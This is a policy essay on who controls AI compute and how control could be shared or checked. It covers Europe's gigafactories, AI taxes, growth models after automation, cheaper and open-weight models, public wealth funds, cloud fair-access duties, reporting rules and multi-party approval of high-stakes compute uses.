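Europe has money and skilled engineers, but also expensive electricity and slow grid connections. Negele and colleagues estimate that its AI developers are 6–12 months behind the leaders. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* argues that for a country that wants data centres, supplying power quickly matters more than cheap energy or tax breaks. Long waits for grid connections are therefore a serious disadvantage, but governments can shorten them more easily than they can find new gas reserves.

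The European Union's main public plan is for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, backed by a €20 billion fund. If all five used GB300s, they would total about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, slightly less than Colossus 2 had in November 2026. The EU also has smaller public "AI factories" built around supercomputers such as Germany's JUPITER, which has about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

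Public data centres on this scale could keep hospitals, ministries and researchers supplied with computing power if a foreign cloud company cut them off, but they couldn't make Europe a rival to Google. The data centres would still depend on American chip designers for replacement chips.

Europe's strongest leverage comes from ASML, the Dutch company that makes EUV machines. If the Netherlands blocked sales of these machines to TSMC, those already in Taiwan would keep working for a while, and the United States could withhold the parts ASML needs to build new ones. The threat would therefore help Europe more in resisting American demands than in making demands of its own.

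### Options for countries without much compute

Most countries will have to rent compute, but the sums needn't be enormous. On the earlier estimate for OpenAI, agents that do the work of a million people would need about 240,000 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents. At Abilene's cost per H100-equivalent, the data centres would cost $7–40 billion, which would be affordable for the Netherlands but not for Kenya. Renting spreads the cost and avoids owning chips that soon go out of date. A country that rents from two or three suppliers is also harder to threaten, although if they are all American, the US government could order them all to stop.

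A government could also tax AI, but if it taxes data centres, their owners may build the next ones elsewhere. Trammell and Patel expect this to happen much faster after full automation. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and, after one of them raises its taxes, reinvests all profits in the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the capital after around a decade if the return is 5% a year, or after one year if the return is 100%.

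A tax on the use of AI services is harder to avoid, because a hospital in Nairobi can't move abroad. But the suppliers' government may retaliate. Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

Some countries earn money and influence from one part of the supply chain. South Korea owns few AI data centres, but its two memory makers supply most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which has been scarce. Such positions take decades to build, so this option is mostly limited to countries that already have one. Others can offer an ally something it lacks. The United States is short of sites with enough electricity, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that permitting problems and political opposition there are getting worse. Canada or Norway could therefore ask for guaranteed access to compute in return for hosting data centres, though the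 next American administration might not honour the guarantee.

### Would poorer countries stop catching up?

South Korea and China became much richer by combining cheap labour with imported machines and methods. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would close this route, a point they credit to the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. In a standard growth model, a country's capital per worker, k, grows at the rate

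$$g = sAk^{\alpha-1} - \delta$$

where s is the fraction of income it saves, A is its level of technology, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, and α is about one third. Because α is less than 1, capital is more productive where it is scarce. A country with an eighth as much capital per worker gets four times as much output from each extra machine, so it tends to grow faster.

If machines no longer need workers, α rises to 1 and the formula becomes

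$$g = sA - \delta$$

After automation, a country's growth rate no longer depends on how much capital it has. If two countries save the same share of income and use the same technology, they grow at the same speed, so one that starts 20 times poorer stays 20 times poorer. Natural resources could help some countries, but they account for a small share of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poorer countries.

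Under the formula, a country can also catch up by saving more. Suppose each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year and 5% of capital wears out annually. A country that saves 40% of its income grows by 15% a year, and one that saves 20% grows by 5%, so the first would close a 20-fold gap in about 33 years. China has saved more than 40% of its income for two decades. Saving that much would be much harder for a country where many people struggle to buy food, and the savings would have to buy productive capital, which export controls may prevent. But a country can buy shares in companies that own compute without importing chips. Norway's national fund already owns more than 1% of Nvidia.

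The argument also depends on automation being complete. Until then, AI could help poor countries catch up faster, because they often lack engineers, doctors and managers, and agents could do some of that work cheaply. Low wages would also delay automation there, since an agent that costs less than an office worker in Zurich may still cost more than an office worker in Dhaka. But countries such as India and the Philippines sell a lot of office work to richer countries, and they could lose those customers to agents well before robots can do farm or factory work.

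Investors might also build automated factories in poor countries, where land is cheap and the sun is strong. Output there could rise quickly while most of the profit went abroad. Residents would receive whatever their government could collect in rent and taxes while competing for the factories with other countries that had empty land.

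## Do cheaper and openly released models make ownership of compute matter less?

A country that can't buy many chips might not need many, because AI models get much cheaper to run every year and some developers publish very good ones for anyone to download. If both trends continue, agents that need a large data centre today could run on a few servers in two or three years, and later perhaps on a laptop. People could then run capable agents without renting computing power from Google or Oracle, and the big owners would lose control over who can use them.

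Schneier and Sanders (2026) suggest in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* that demand for centralised computing may well decline. Chinese developers are making top models smaller, enthusiasts are shrinking open-weight models to fit their own computers, and Apple and Google both support running models on phones. Schneier and Sanders compare the data-centre boom to the fibre-optic cable bubble of the early 2000s. They still think AI companies' wealth and power are the greatest danger, so they don't expect smaller models to solve the whole problem.

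### How fast AI is getting cheaper

To estimate that AI gets about 13 times cheaper every year, Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

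The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye think developers may charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall in price comes from lower profits rather than from the work needing less compute.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues measured training instead. They put models and benchmarks on a single scale, then used data on training compute to separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs. They found that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability fell about sixfold each year. It may fall faster for developers who are catching up, because they can copy what already works. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a much higher rate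 for them, though a commenter on the post called it an overestimate.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that much of the recent growth in capability came from better methods, not just more compute, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than outsiders had assumed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid progress in methods. Three successive Claude Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and an algorithm rewards good results. Scores for predicting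 text don't reflect this stage, as Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but it uses compute too.

These estimates can't be multiplied together or used interchangeably. Cheaper training doesn't necessarily make the finished model cheaper to run, and the price of running it also depends on chip prices and profit margins. A developer with a better method can build the same model for less or a better one for the same money, and leading developers have mostly chosen to build better ones.

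### An owner with 100 times as much compute

Suppose one company has a million H100-equivalents and another has 10,000. An agent good enough for some job needs one H100-equivalent today, and better methods cut that requirement 13-fold a year for both companies.

| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company's agents | 1 million | 13 million | 169 million |
| Small company's agents | 10,000 | 130,000 | 1.69 million |
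| Ratio | 100 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 100 to 1 |

The small company can run a million agents, as many as the large one runs today, after

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln 13} \approx 1.8 \text{ years}$$

At 4.7-fold a year, it would take three years. The true time is probably more than 1.8 years, because a company that runs agents on its own chips gains nothing when other sellers' profit margins shrink. But at either rate, the small company only reaches where the large one used to be.

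Cheaper and openly released models are enough for many purposes. A hospital that wants software to read X-rays as well as a good radiologist doesn't suffer if another hospital has 100 times as many agents. As models become more efficient, more people can run one with any given level of ability, and a delay of a few years may be tolerable.

In a contest, having more than the other side is what matters. Two trading firms might look for the same underpriced share, or two laboratories might race to patent the same drug. Economists often describe contests with a formula from Gordon Tullock:

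$$p = \frac{x^{r}}{x^{r} + y^{r}}$$

Here p is the chance that a side with compute x beats a side with compute y, and r measures how decisive compute is. If better methods make everyone's compute 13 times as useful, the 13s cancel and p stays the same.

With 100 times as much compute, the larger side wins 99% of the time if r is 1, 76% if r is 0.25, and 61% if r is 0.1. Nobody has measured r for work done by agents, and it must vary a lot. It would be low where luck or local knowledge matters, but could be high in computer security, where an attacker with far more agents may find a flaw that the defender's agents missed. A small firm can survive losing three sales out of four, but a hospital's defenders need to stop every attack.

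Cheaper agents also reduce the share of income that goes to workers rather than owners of compute. In Restrepo's model, 100 workers alongside 1,000 units of compute receive 9% of income. If each unit of compute becomes 13 times as productive, the workers' pay stays the same but their share drops below 1%.

### Open-weight models at the end of 2026

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. For each open model, Raschka looked up its score on an index that combines many tests, then found when a publicly available closed model first scored as high.

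| Open-weight model | When | Days behind |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | at release, 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | at release, 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | at release, 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | at release, 4 November 2026 | 64 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 3 December 2026 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo | 3 December 2026 | 177 |

The best open model was about three months behind the best available model, and the best American open model was about six months behind. The real gap is larger if developers are holding back stronger models, as Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly are.

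The gap also depends on the task. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% on hacking tests in July, while top American models averaged 76.2%. That month AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put the lag on such tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Moonshot then deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before publishing it. Anyone relying on open models depends on which abilities the developers leave in and on whether they keep publishing models at all.

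Downloading K3.1 Pro is free, but running it takes expensive hardware. It is built on the same base as K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Stored at four bits each, a common way to save space, the weights would fill 1.4 terabytes. A GB300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so five chips could barely hold the model, and a server with eight would leave room for the agents' session records. At about $50,000 per chip, the server would cost roughly $400,000, which many universities and medium-sized firms could afford.

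Although everyone gets the same weights, very few can pay to run a million agents. If K3.1 Pro ran as efficiently as DeepSeek V4 Pro did in Nvidia's tests, a million agents would need about 17,400 GB300s. A data centre with that many would cost around $1.4 billion at Abilene's prices.

Three days after Moonshot unveiled K3, demand overwhelmed its chips and it stopped accepting new subscribers, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Publishing the weights let companies with more compute run the model instead. One such company, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). That is twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled in late March.

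Open models threaten OpenAI and Anthropic more than Microsoft or Oracle, because Microsoft and Oracle can rent out chips whichever model the customer prefers. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro launched at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and scored almost as well on one widely used index. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Willison quotes, says developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. A shorter lead leaves them less time to do that.

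The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks the threat is smaller than it looks. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), he points out that closed models are getting cheaper too. OpenAI achieved the 725-fold price cut on the science exam with a closed model.

Open models weaken the owners' power to refuse service. If an American company cut off a foreign ministry's agents, the ministry could load Kimi or Ergo onto other chips and lose some months of progress. It would still need the chips, so open models protect a government with its own data centre much better than one that rents all its computing power.

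### Phones, home computers and training over the internet

The best open model that fits on a home computer's graphics card trails the leading models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. When people run a model on their own machine, nobody can cut off their access remotely, raise the model's price or read what it writes. For a journalist or a small business, that could matter more than having the best model.

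But a home computer can't run many agents. A top graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory holds at most 64 billion weights at four bits each, about a fortieth as many as K3 has. It also wastes capacity, because it usually reads the weights for one agent at a time rather than for hundreds. If everyone moved their agents home, the world would probably need more chips to do the same work. A phone battery holds around 15 watt-hours, so a model drawing five watts would drain it in three hours.

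Owners of home computers could also pool them. If 100 million gaming computers each had a twentieth of an H100's speed, they would add up to 5 million H100-equivalents, about what Google owned at the end of 2025. But slow home connections would make it hard to train a model on them, because in ordinary training chips exchange results after every small step. An update for a model with 10 billion weights is about 20 gigabytes, which takes nearly half an hour to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection and a fraction of a second over the links inside an Nvidia rack.

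Researchers have found partial solutions. In 2023 a Google DeepMind team showed that groups of machines could train separately for hundreds of steps before comparing results. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used this idea to train a model with 10 billion weights across three continents. The run used servers full of H100s rather than home computers, and took around 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26.

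Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better, because each machine can attempt tasks on its own and send back only the results. Prime Intellect trained a larger model that way in 2025. As reinforcement learning becomes a bigger part of training, volunteers could contribute more. They would still compete with companies that add millions of chips a year and can run the same methods over much faster connections.

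### Would cheaper AI reduce demand for compute?

When something gets cheaper, people usually use more of it, but total spending rises only if use grows faster than the price falls, as it has so far. If the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, it falls about 2,200-fold over three years. In roughly that time, Anthropic's annual compute bill grew about 90-fold, according to figures from Epoch AI. Some of that spending went to research, but customers also moved to better models and gave them longer jobs.

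*The Price of Progress (2025)* found that the price of running the leading models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of any fixed level of performance fell. The leading models were becoming larger and doing more reasoning before answering. Developers now sell extra reasoning as an option. Willison notes that K3.1 Pro has three reasoning levels and a version that runs two to three times as fast for twice the price. A richer user can therefore buy more thorough or faster work even when others have the same open model.

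Demand for extra reasoning may run out for some jobs. Once an agent files a tax return correctly, nobody needs to pay for a smarter one. If most work were like that, a few years of 13-fold improvement could leave the world with far more chips than it needed, and the rent from owning them would collapse.

A crash in AI might play out like the fibre-optic bubble. Global Crossing spent more than $10 billion on a worldwide cable network and went bankrupt in 2002. A Singapore company then bought control of it for $250 million. People went on using the cables as internet traffic kept growing. An AI crash could likewise ruin today's owners without spreading ownership more widely, because the most likely buyers of cheap data centres are companies that still have cash. Chips lose value much faster than cables, though, so buyers would have to replace the chips within several years to stay ahead.

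### Do efficiency methods stay secret?

The 100-to-1 example assumes that both companies get the same improvements at the same time. Developers try hard to prevent this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it contained "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic also believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors.

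But secrets have leaked fairly quickly. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, each beginning when a leading developer found a new approach. The time open models took to catch up with the first closed model roughly halved from each era to the next. Rivals worked out the methods, and some used distillation, training a model on another model's answers.

A short lead in models matters much less than a large lead in chips. If costs fall 13-fold a year, a follower that is 93 days behind pays about 1.9 times as much to run an equivalent agent, so a 100-to-1 advantage in chips becomes roughly 190 to 1. But the follower also saves money by copying. OpenAI used about half its compute for research in 2025, and a company that did almost no research could use nearly all of its own to run agents, which would bring the ratio back to about 95 to 1. The delay matters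 more when the leader has an ability that the follower lacks, since three months may be long enough to break into a network or win a patent.

Some methods also help large companies more, even when everyone knows them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs a lot but small ones only a little. In an invented example, one technique raises efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A small company could read about the technique and get almost nothing from it.

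Finding new methods takes compute as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

With the same researchers and 100 times the compute, a company would make progress about eight times as fast, though the exponents behind this estimate are guesses. Until now, smaller developers have been able to copy most of what the larger ones discovered. Copying would become harder if the leaders kept their best models for internal use, because rivals can't distil a model they can't access.

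## How could control over compute be shared or checked?

Proposals to share the income from AI chips, share access to them and limit what their controllers can do often get mixed together, although achieving one may do nothing for the others. Norway's national fund owns more than 1% of Nvidia, so Norwegians earn some of the profit from AI chips, but owning the shares doesn't let them use the chips or decide what runs on them. A student with an hour on a public supercomputer can use its chips but earns no profit from them. A law that stopped the police from running surveillance agents without a warrant would limit what the chips' controllers could do to people, without giving people any income or access.

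Owning shares brings income but rarely control over the company. Other shareholders can't outvote Zuckerberg at Meta, and the cloud companies with stakes in Anthropic mostly hold non-voting stock.

Few of the stronger proposals were law at the end of 2026.

| Measure | Aim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on tokens or AI revenue | income | proposed in Congress |
| Digital services taxes | income | law in some countries, including Britain and France |
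| Public fund holding half of AI companies' shares | income and some control | proposed in Congress |
| Public computing for researchers | access | exists on a small scale |
| A share of compute for every person | access | an idea |
| Rules that make it easier to change cloud provider | access | law in the EU |
| Duty on clouds to serve rivals fairly | access | proposed by legal scholars |
| Reporting the risks of internal AI use | limits | law in California |
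| Reporting large computing clusters | limits | required in the US in 2023, revoked in 2025 |
| Approval by several parties for high-stakes uses | limits | proposed |
| Models that refuse unlawful orders | limits | voluntary |

### Taxes on AI

AI companies pay far too little tax to replace the taxes on wages that provide most American federal revenue. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that the leading developers have mostly made losses, so they pay no federal corporate income tax, and that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. The paper's options include taxes on data centres' electricity, on chips and on companies that lay off workers.

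A House bill from the summer of 2026 would tax large AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise automatically if unemployment went above 5%, and the money would pay for jobs in areas such as construction and child care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). In August, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $105 billion a year, so a 3% tax would raise around $3 billion from them, compared with the more than $5 trillion the federal government collects each year. The tax would matter only if AI revenue or unemployment became much higher, which is the situation its sponsors have in mind.

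Some people have proposed a fixed charge per token instead. The commentator Dave Friedman, as summarised in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026), argues that token prices fall so quickly that such a charge would soon be either prohibitive or trivial, and that developers could reduce it by changing how they divide text into tokens. Taxing the value of tokens, as the House bill does, largely avoids both problems.

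Friedman also objects that a tax on American developers would subsidise foreign ones. Congress could answer this by taxing every sale of tokens to an American customer, wherever the seller is based. But a firm that ran Kimi on its own servers would buy no tokens, so only a tax on chips or electricity would reach it.

Trammell and Patel want a worldwide tax on capital, with rates that rise with wealth. A country that adopted such a tax alone would lose investment, and would lose it faster after automation than today. Investors now need places with skilled workers, but automated factories could be built on almost any empty land, or perhaps in international waters or space. Other governments can now threaten tax havens with sanctions because the havens' economies are small. After automation, a haven that attracted most of the world's capital might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

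Governments have tried a modest version. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals' profits. In January 2026, they agreed to exempt American multinationals, including all five hyperscalers, from its main rules.

A capital tax would also slow growth. In the earlier simple model of an automated economy, a country that saves 40% of its income grows by 15% a year. If the tax led people to save only 30%, growth would drop to 10%, and after 20 years the economy would be less than half the size it would have been without the tax. It would still be nearly seven times its starting size. Trammell and Patel think the loss is worth accepting to keep ownership widely spread.

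They also suggest taxing large inheritances, because people seem to care less about money they leave behind than about money they will spend, so the tax should do less to discourage saving. Land taxes don't discourage investment, and land can't be moved abroad to avoid them, but they can't raise more than the land earns.

### A simulated country that imports its AI

Most countries will buy AI from foreign companies, and Wossnig built a simulation to find out which taxes would work for them. It follows 2,000 households for 600 periods while robots take over routine work and AI takes over office work. The owner of the AI model charges a licence fee equal to a quarter of the value produced in the office half of the economy:

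$$\text{licence fee} \approx 0.25 \times 0.52 \approx 13\% \text{ of national output}$$

In the main version, the owner is abroad and uses the fee income to buy up the country's capital. Wossnig is thinking of Britain renting agents from a company like OpenAI.

| Policy | Revenue from automation taxes (% of output) | Share of the country's capital that foreigners end up owning |
|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0 | 69% |
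| 15% tax on robots' income | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% digital tax on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on fees leaving the country, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |
| Four fifths of AI servers abroad, no special tax | 0 | 69% |
| Robot tax, digital tax and servers at home | 5.2 | 48% |

A robot tax is easy to collect because robots have to be in the country where they work. But there is little to tax, because competition has already driven down the profit on robots. The lasting profit goes into the licence fee, which ordinary corporate tax misses because companies deduct it as a cost. Moving the servers into the country makes almost no difference in the long run, because the customer still pays the fee to the model's foreign owner.

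If the owner lives in the country, as in the United States, inequality at home is higher, but foreigners don't buy up the capital. A wealth tax can reduce that inequality because the government can tax a resident owner.

The 69% figure is an extreme case because the simulated country has no foreign trade, so the owner can spend its fees only on local assets. When Wossnig lets the owner take all of its fees home as goods, the owner ends up with none of the country's capital, but the country's output is about 30% lower. If the owner can book its fees in a low-tax country, the taxes raise less. In one test, revenue fell from 7.6% to 5.3% of output.

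The profit is also an assumption, since Wossnig based the 25% fee on evidence about other industries. If competition from open-weight models eliminated that profit, the foreign owner would stop accumulating capital and the government would have nothing to tax. A poor country might welcome that, particularly as the United States has threatened tariffs against countries with digital taxes.

The finding about domestic compute is the least reliable. Wossnig assumes that anyone can rent similar chips, so chip owners earn only an ordinary return. But in 2026 GPU rents rose, while Anthropic's compute bill pushed it into a loss. If chips stayed scarce, more of the profit would go to their owners, and a country would gain more by having some. The simulation also leaves out the risk that a foreign government orders a cloud company to cut a country off, which is the main reason many governments want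 data centres at home.

### Public funds and wider shareholding

A government could take shares in AI companies instead of taxing them. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks ways of spreading the gains by how much control they would give citizens over capital. Donations from the rich would give them none. A universal basic income, in which the government sends everyone cash, would give them a little, because citizens still vote for the people who tax and regulate companies. With a public wealth fund, the state could also vote as a shareholder, and it would keep receiving dividends if the company moved abroad. Giving shares directly to citizens would remove the state as go-between.

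At the far end of Trammell and Ho's ranking, each citizen would own some machines and have a switch to turn them off. They admit that this sounds cartoonish and could be very dangerous, but it would give people something like the power to strike.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would require a one-time transfer of half the shares of large AI companies to a public fund. A seven-member commission would run the fund and have votes and board seats at those companies. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* says the fund would pay out 5% of its value each year. The Center Square reports that Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion, so the payout would be about $1,000 a year for every American.

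AI companies have suggested milder versions. An OpenAI policy paper from April 2026 proposed a public wealth fund that AI companies would partly finance (Fortune, 2026). Sam Altman later suggested that each leading company give 5% of its equity, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). At Sanders's valuation, 5% would pay each American about $100 a year. Trump administration officials have discussed putting AI shares into "Trump Accounts", investment accounts for children, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*.

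Critics of Sanders's bill told The Center Square that it would drive AI companies abroad. A company can't escape a tax on its existing shares by moving later, but investors might fear a second tax and put their next data centre elsewhere. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* points out that the bill would cover companies with as little as $200 million in receipts, and warns that government directors would have perverse incentives. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that even a small stake would give the government a financial reason to help AI companies grow. That could lead it to regulate them less strictly.

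A fund could keep politicians out of the boardroom by holding non-voting shares, but citizens would then receive income without any control over the compute. A fund that votes its shares would give whoever appoints its commissioners a say in both the companies and the state.

The payments may also be unreliable. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the annual dividend from the state's oil fund roughly in half, and the state's Supreme Court ruled that this was legal. A broader worry is that states will stop supporting people whose work has no value. Trammell and Ho reply that rich countries already support the elderly and disabled. This is encouraging, but workers pay for most of that support and expect to need it themselves one day. Owners of automated companies might not expect to need it.

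### Public computers and personal shares

The United States has run a pilot of its National AI Research Resource since 2024. Researchers can apply for time on government supercomputers, or for cloud credits and other help that companies donate. In 2023, the official task force that designed the full version proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. Anthropic spent about $2.6 billion on compute every four weeks in the summer of 2026.

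| Fleet | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | about 5,400 |
| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 |
| El Capitan, US government | about 44,500 |
| Five planned EU gigafactories, if they use GB300s | about 1.3 million |
| OpenAI's use, December 2025 | 1.7 million |
| Google's holding, end of 2025 | about 5 million |

The age of public machines widens the gap. If JUPITER's chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro as well as an H200 did in Artificial Analysis's test, JUPITER could run about 34,000 agents at once. The planned EU gigafactories could run almost 29 million. Small public machines are still useful for training students and for testing companies' models independently. But a government that wants to run its hospitals on its own agents needs a site closer in size to the gigafactories, and has to keep replacing the chips.

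Public compute also gives the state more power, because the ministry that owns the machines can decide who uses them. Governments could leave that decision to an independent body, as many do with research grants, but it would have trouble resisting the government in an emergency.

In 2024 Altman suggested that everyone might one day receive a slice of the compute that runs a future GPT model, which they could use, sell or donate. If the world's AI compute comes to 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, sharing it equally would give each person about nine minutes a day on an H100. By caseymilkweed's estimate that an hour of expert work takes half an hour of chip time, that is enough for about 18 minutes of expert work. This assumes nobody keeps any compute for research, adverts or anything else. If Americans shared only the compute in their own country, each would get over two and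 a half hours of chip time a day.

A slice of compute could be worth more than cash in a shortage, because its owner wouldn't have to outbid Google for it. But many people would need money more than agents and would sell their slices, probably to large companies. The plan would then work like a basic income that rose and fell with chip rents. And if the slice could run only OpenAI's model, OpenAI would still decide what people could do with it.

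### Making clouds serve rivals

In 1912 the US Supreme Court considered a group of railways that controlled the bridges and terminals at St. Louis. Competing railways couldn't practically cross the Mississippi there without them. The court ordered the group to let other railways join or use the terminals on reasonable terms. The legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman propose similar duties for cloud companies. Google might then have to offer its TPUs to Anthropic on the same terms as to its own AI developers.

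No such duty exists for AI compute. The closest law is the EU's Data Act, which since September 2025 has required cloud companies to help customers switch to competitors, and from January 2027 bans charges for switching. The Act makes leaving cheaper but doesn't require anyone to sell a customer more chips.

The usual objection to making companies share is that they will build less. This concern is partly justified for compute, because a chip running Claude can't run Gemini at the same time, whereas a bridge can often carry another train. Under a fair-access rule, someone would have to decide how many chips each rival gets, and a regulator could easily get this wrong. A narrower rule might ban sudden cut-offs and require equal prices for spare capacity. That would protect a tenant like Anthropic from losing its compute overnight, and owners would still choose how much to build and keep for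 themselves.

### Reporting what companies have and do

Governments could require companies to report their chips, which would replace outsiders' rough estimates of who owns compute. The EU already requires most data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy use, but this doesn't reveal how many AI chips they have or who uses those chips.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to give the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The law defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer. As training becomes more efficient, a law based on a company's total compute, or on what its models can do, would probably miss less.

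Companies object that reports could reveal secrets to competitors or help foreign attackers choose targets. But companies could report confidentially to a regulator, and anyone can already buy satellite images of the largest sites. Reporting doesn't stop anyone from misusing compute, but without it a legislature may not learn that a company has set aside half its chips for a secret project.

### Several keys

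Some uses of compute, such as giving an executive 100,000 agents with no usage logs or training a model for the army, might be dangerous enough to need more than one person's approval. The organisation that looks after the internet's address system already protects its master key this way. Each site that stores the key has seven outside key-holders, and staff can't use the key there unless at least three of them take part.

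Suppose an AI company needs three of five key-holders to approve such a project, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly agreeing to a bad one. If they decide independently, the chance that a bad project goes ahead is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.2^{k}\, 0.8^{5-k} \approx 6\%$$

If the chief executive appoints all five key-holders and can dismiss them, they won't decide independently, and the chance could be close to 20% or much higher. The keys are also useless if an engineer can start the agents without them. So the key-holders would need different employers, and outside inspectors would have to check that the software enforced the key-holders' decisions.

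Requiring approval from key-holders causes delay, and a company defending itself against a cyberattack, or a country facing a rival with fewer rules, can't wait for a committee. Key-holders could approve defensive uses in advance and review them afterwards. Deciding whether the government should hold a key is harder. The government has to trust the company if it has no key, but it could use a key to demand favours in return for approval. Giving keys to a court or to both parties in a legislature would reduce this danger.

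Competition law offers only limited help, because it says little about what a company does with compute it acquired lawfully.

Developers can also train a model to refuse some orders. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic instructs the model to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic. A model that refused only unlawful orders would arguably meet the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses", since Congress would set the limit. But the model would have to judge what was lawful within seconds, using facts supplied by the person giving the order. Anyone who holds the weights can also retrain the model to obey, so refusal protects people less well from the company than from its customers.

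### Before or after automation?

In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher argues that people must establish checks on power before strong AI arrives, because they may be unable to afterwards. Wossnig's work gives some support for acting early on inequality. In one experiment, the later a wealth tax began, the more inequality remained, and each further delay did more harm than the last.

Trammell and Patel worry less about redistribution. They expect it to become easier as long as democracy survives, because governments will no longer need to let people keep high earnings to make them work hard. They also doubt that people need economically useful jobs to have power, since people who could cause enough disruption might still make governments listen. But Trammell and Patel accept that democracy won't survive by default.

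The House bill shows how a legislature could act early without imposing large costs now, because its tax rates rise only if jobs disappear. A later Congress could repeal it, and would be more likely to do so if AI companies had become its main source of money. Shares that citizens already own would be harder to take away, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes.

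Limits on military and police agents can't safely be delayed, because once a president has an army that obeys only the president, Congress can still pass a law against it but will have nobody to enforce it. Tax rates can probably wait, since voters can raise them for as long as elections and tax collectors work.
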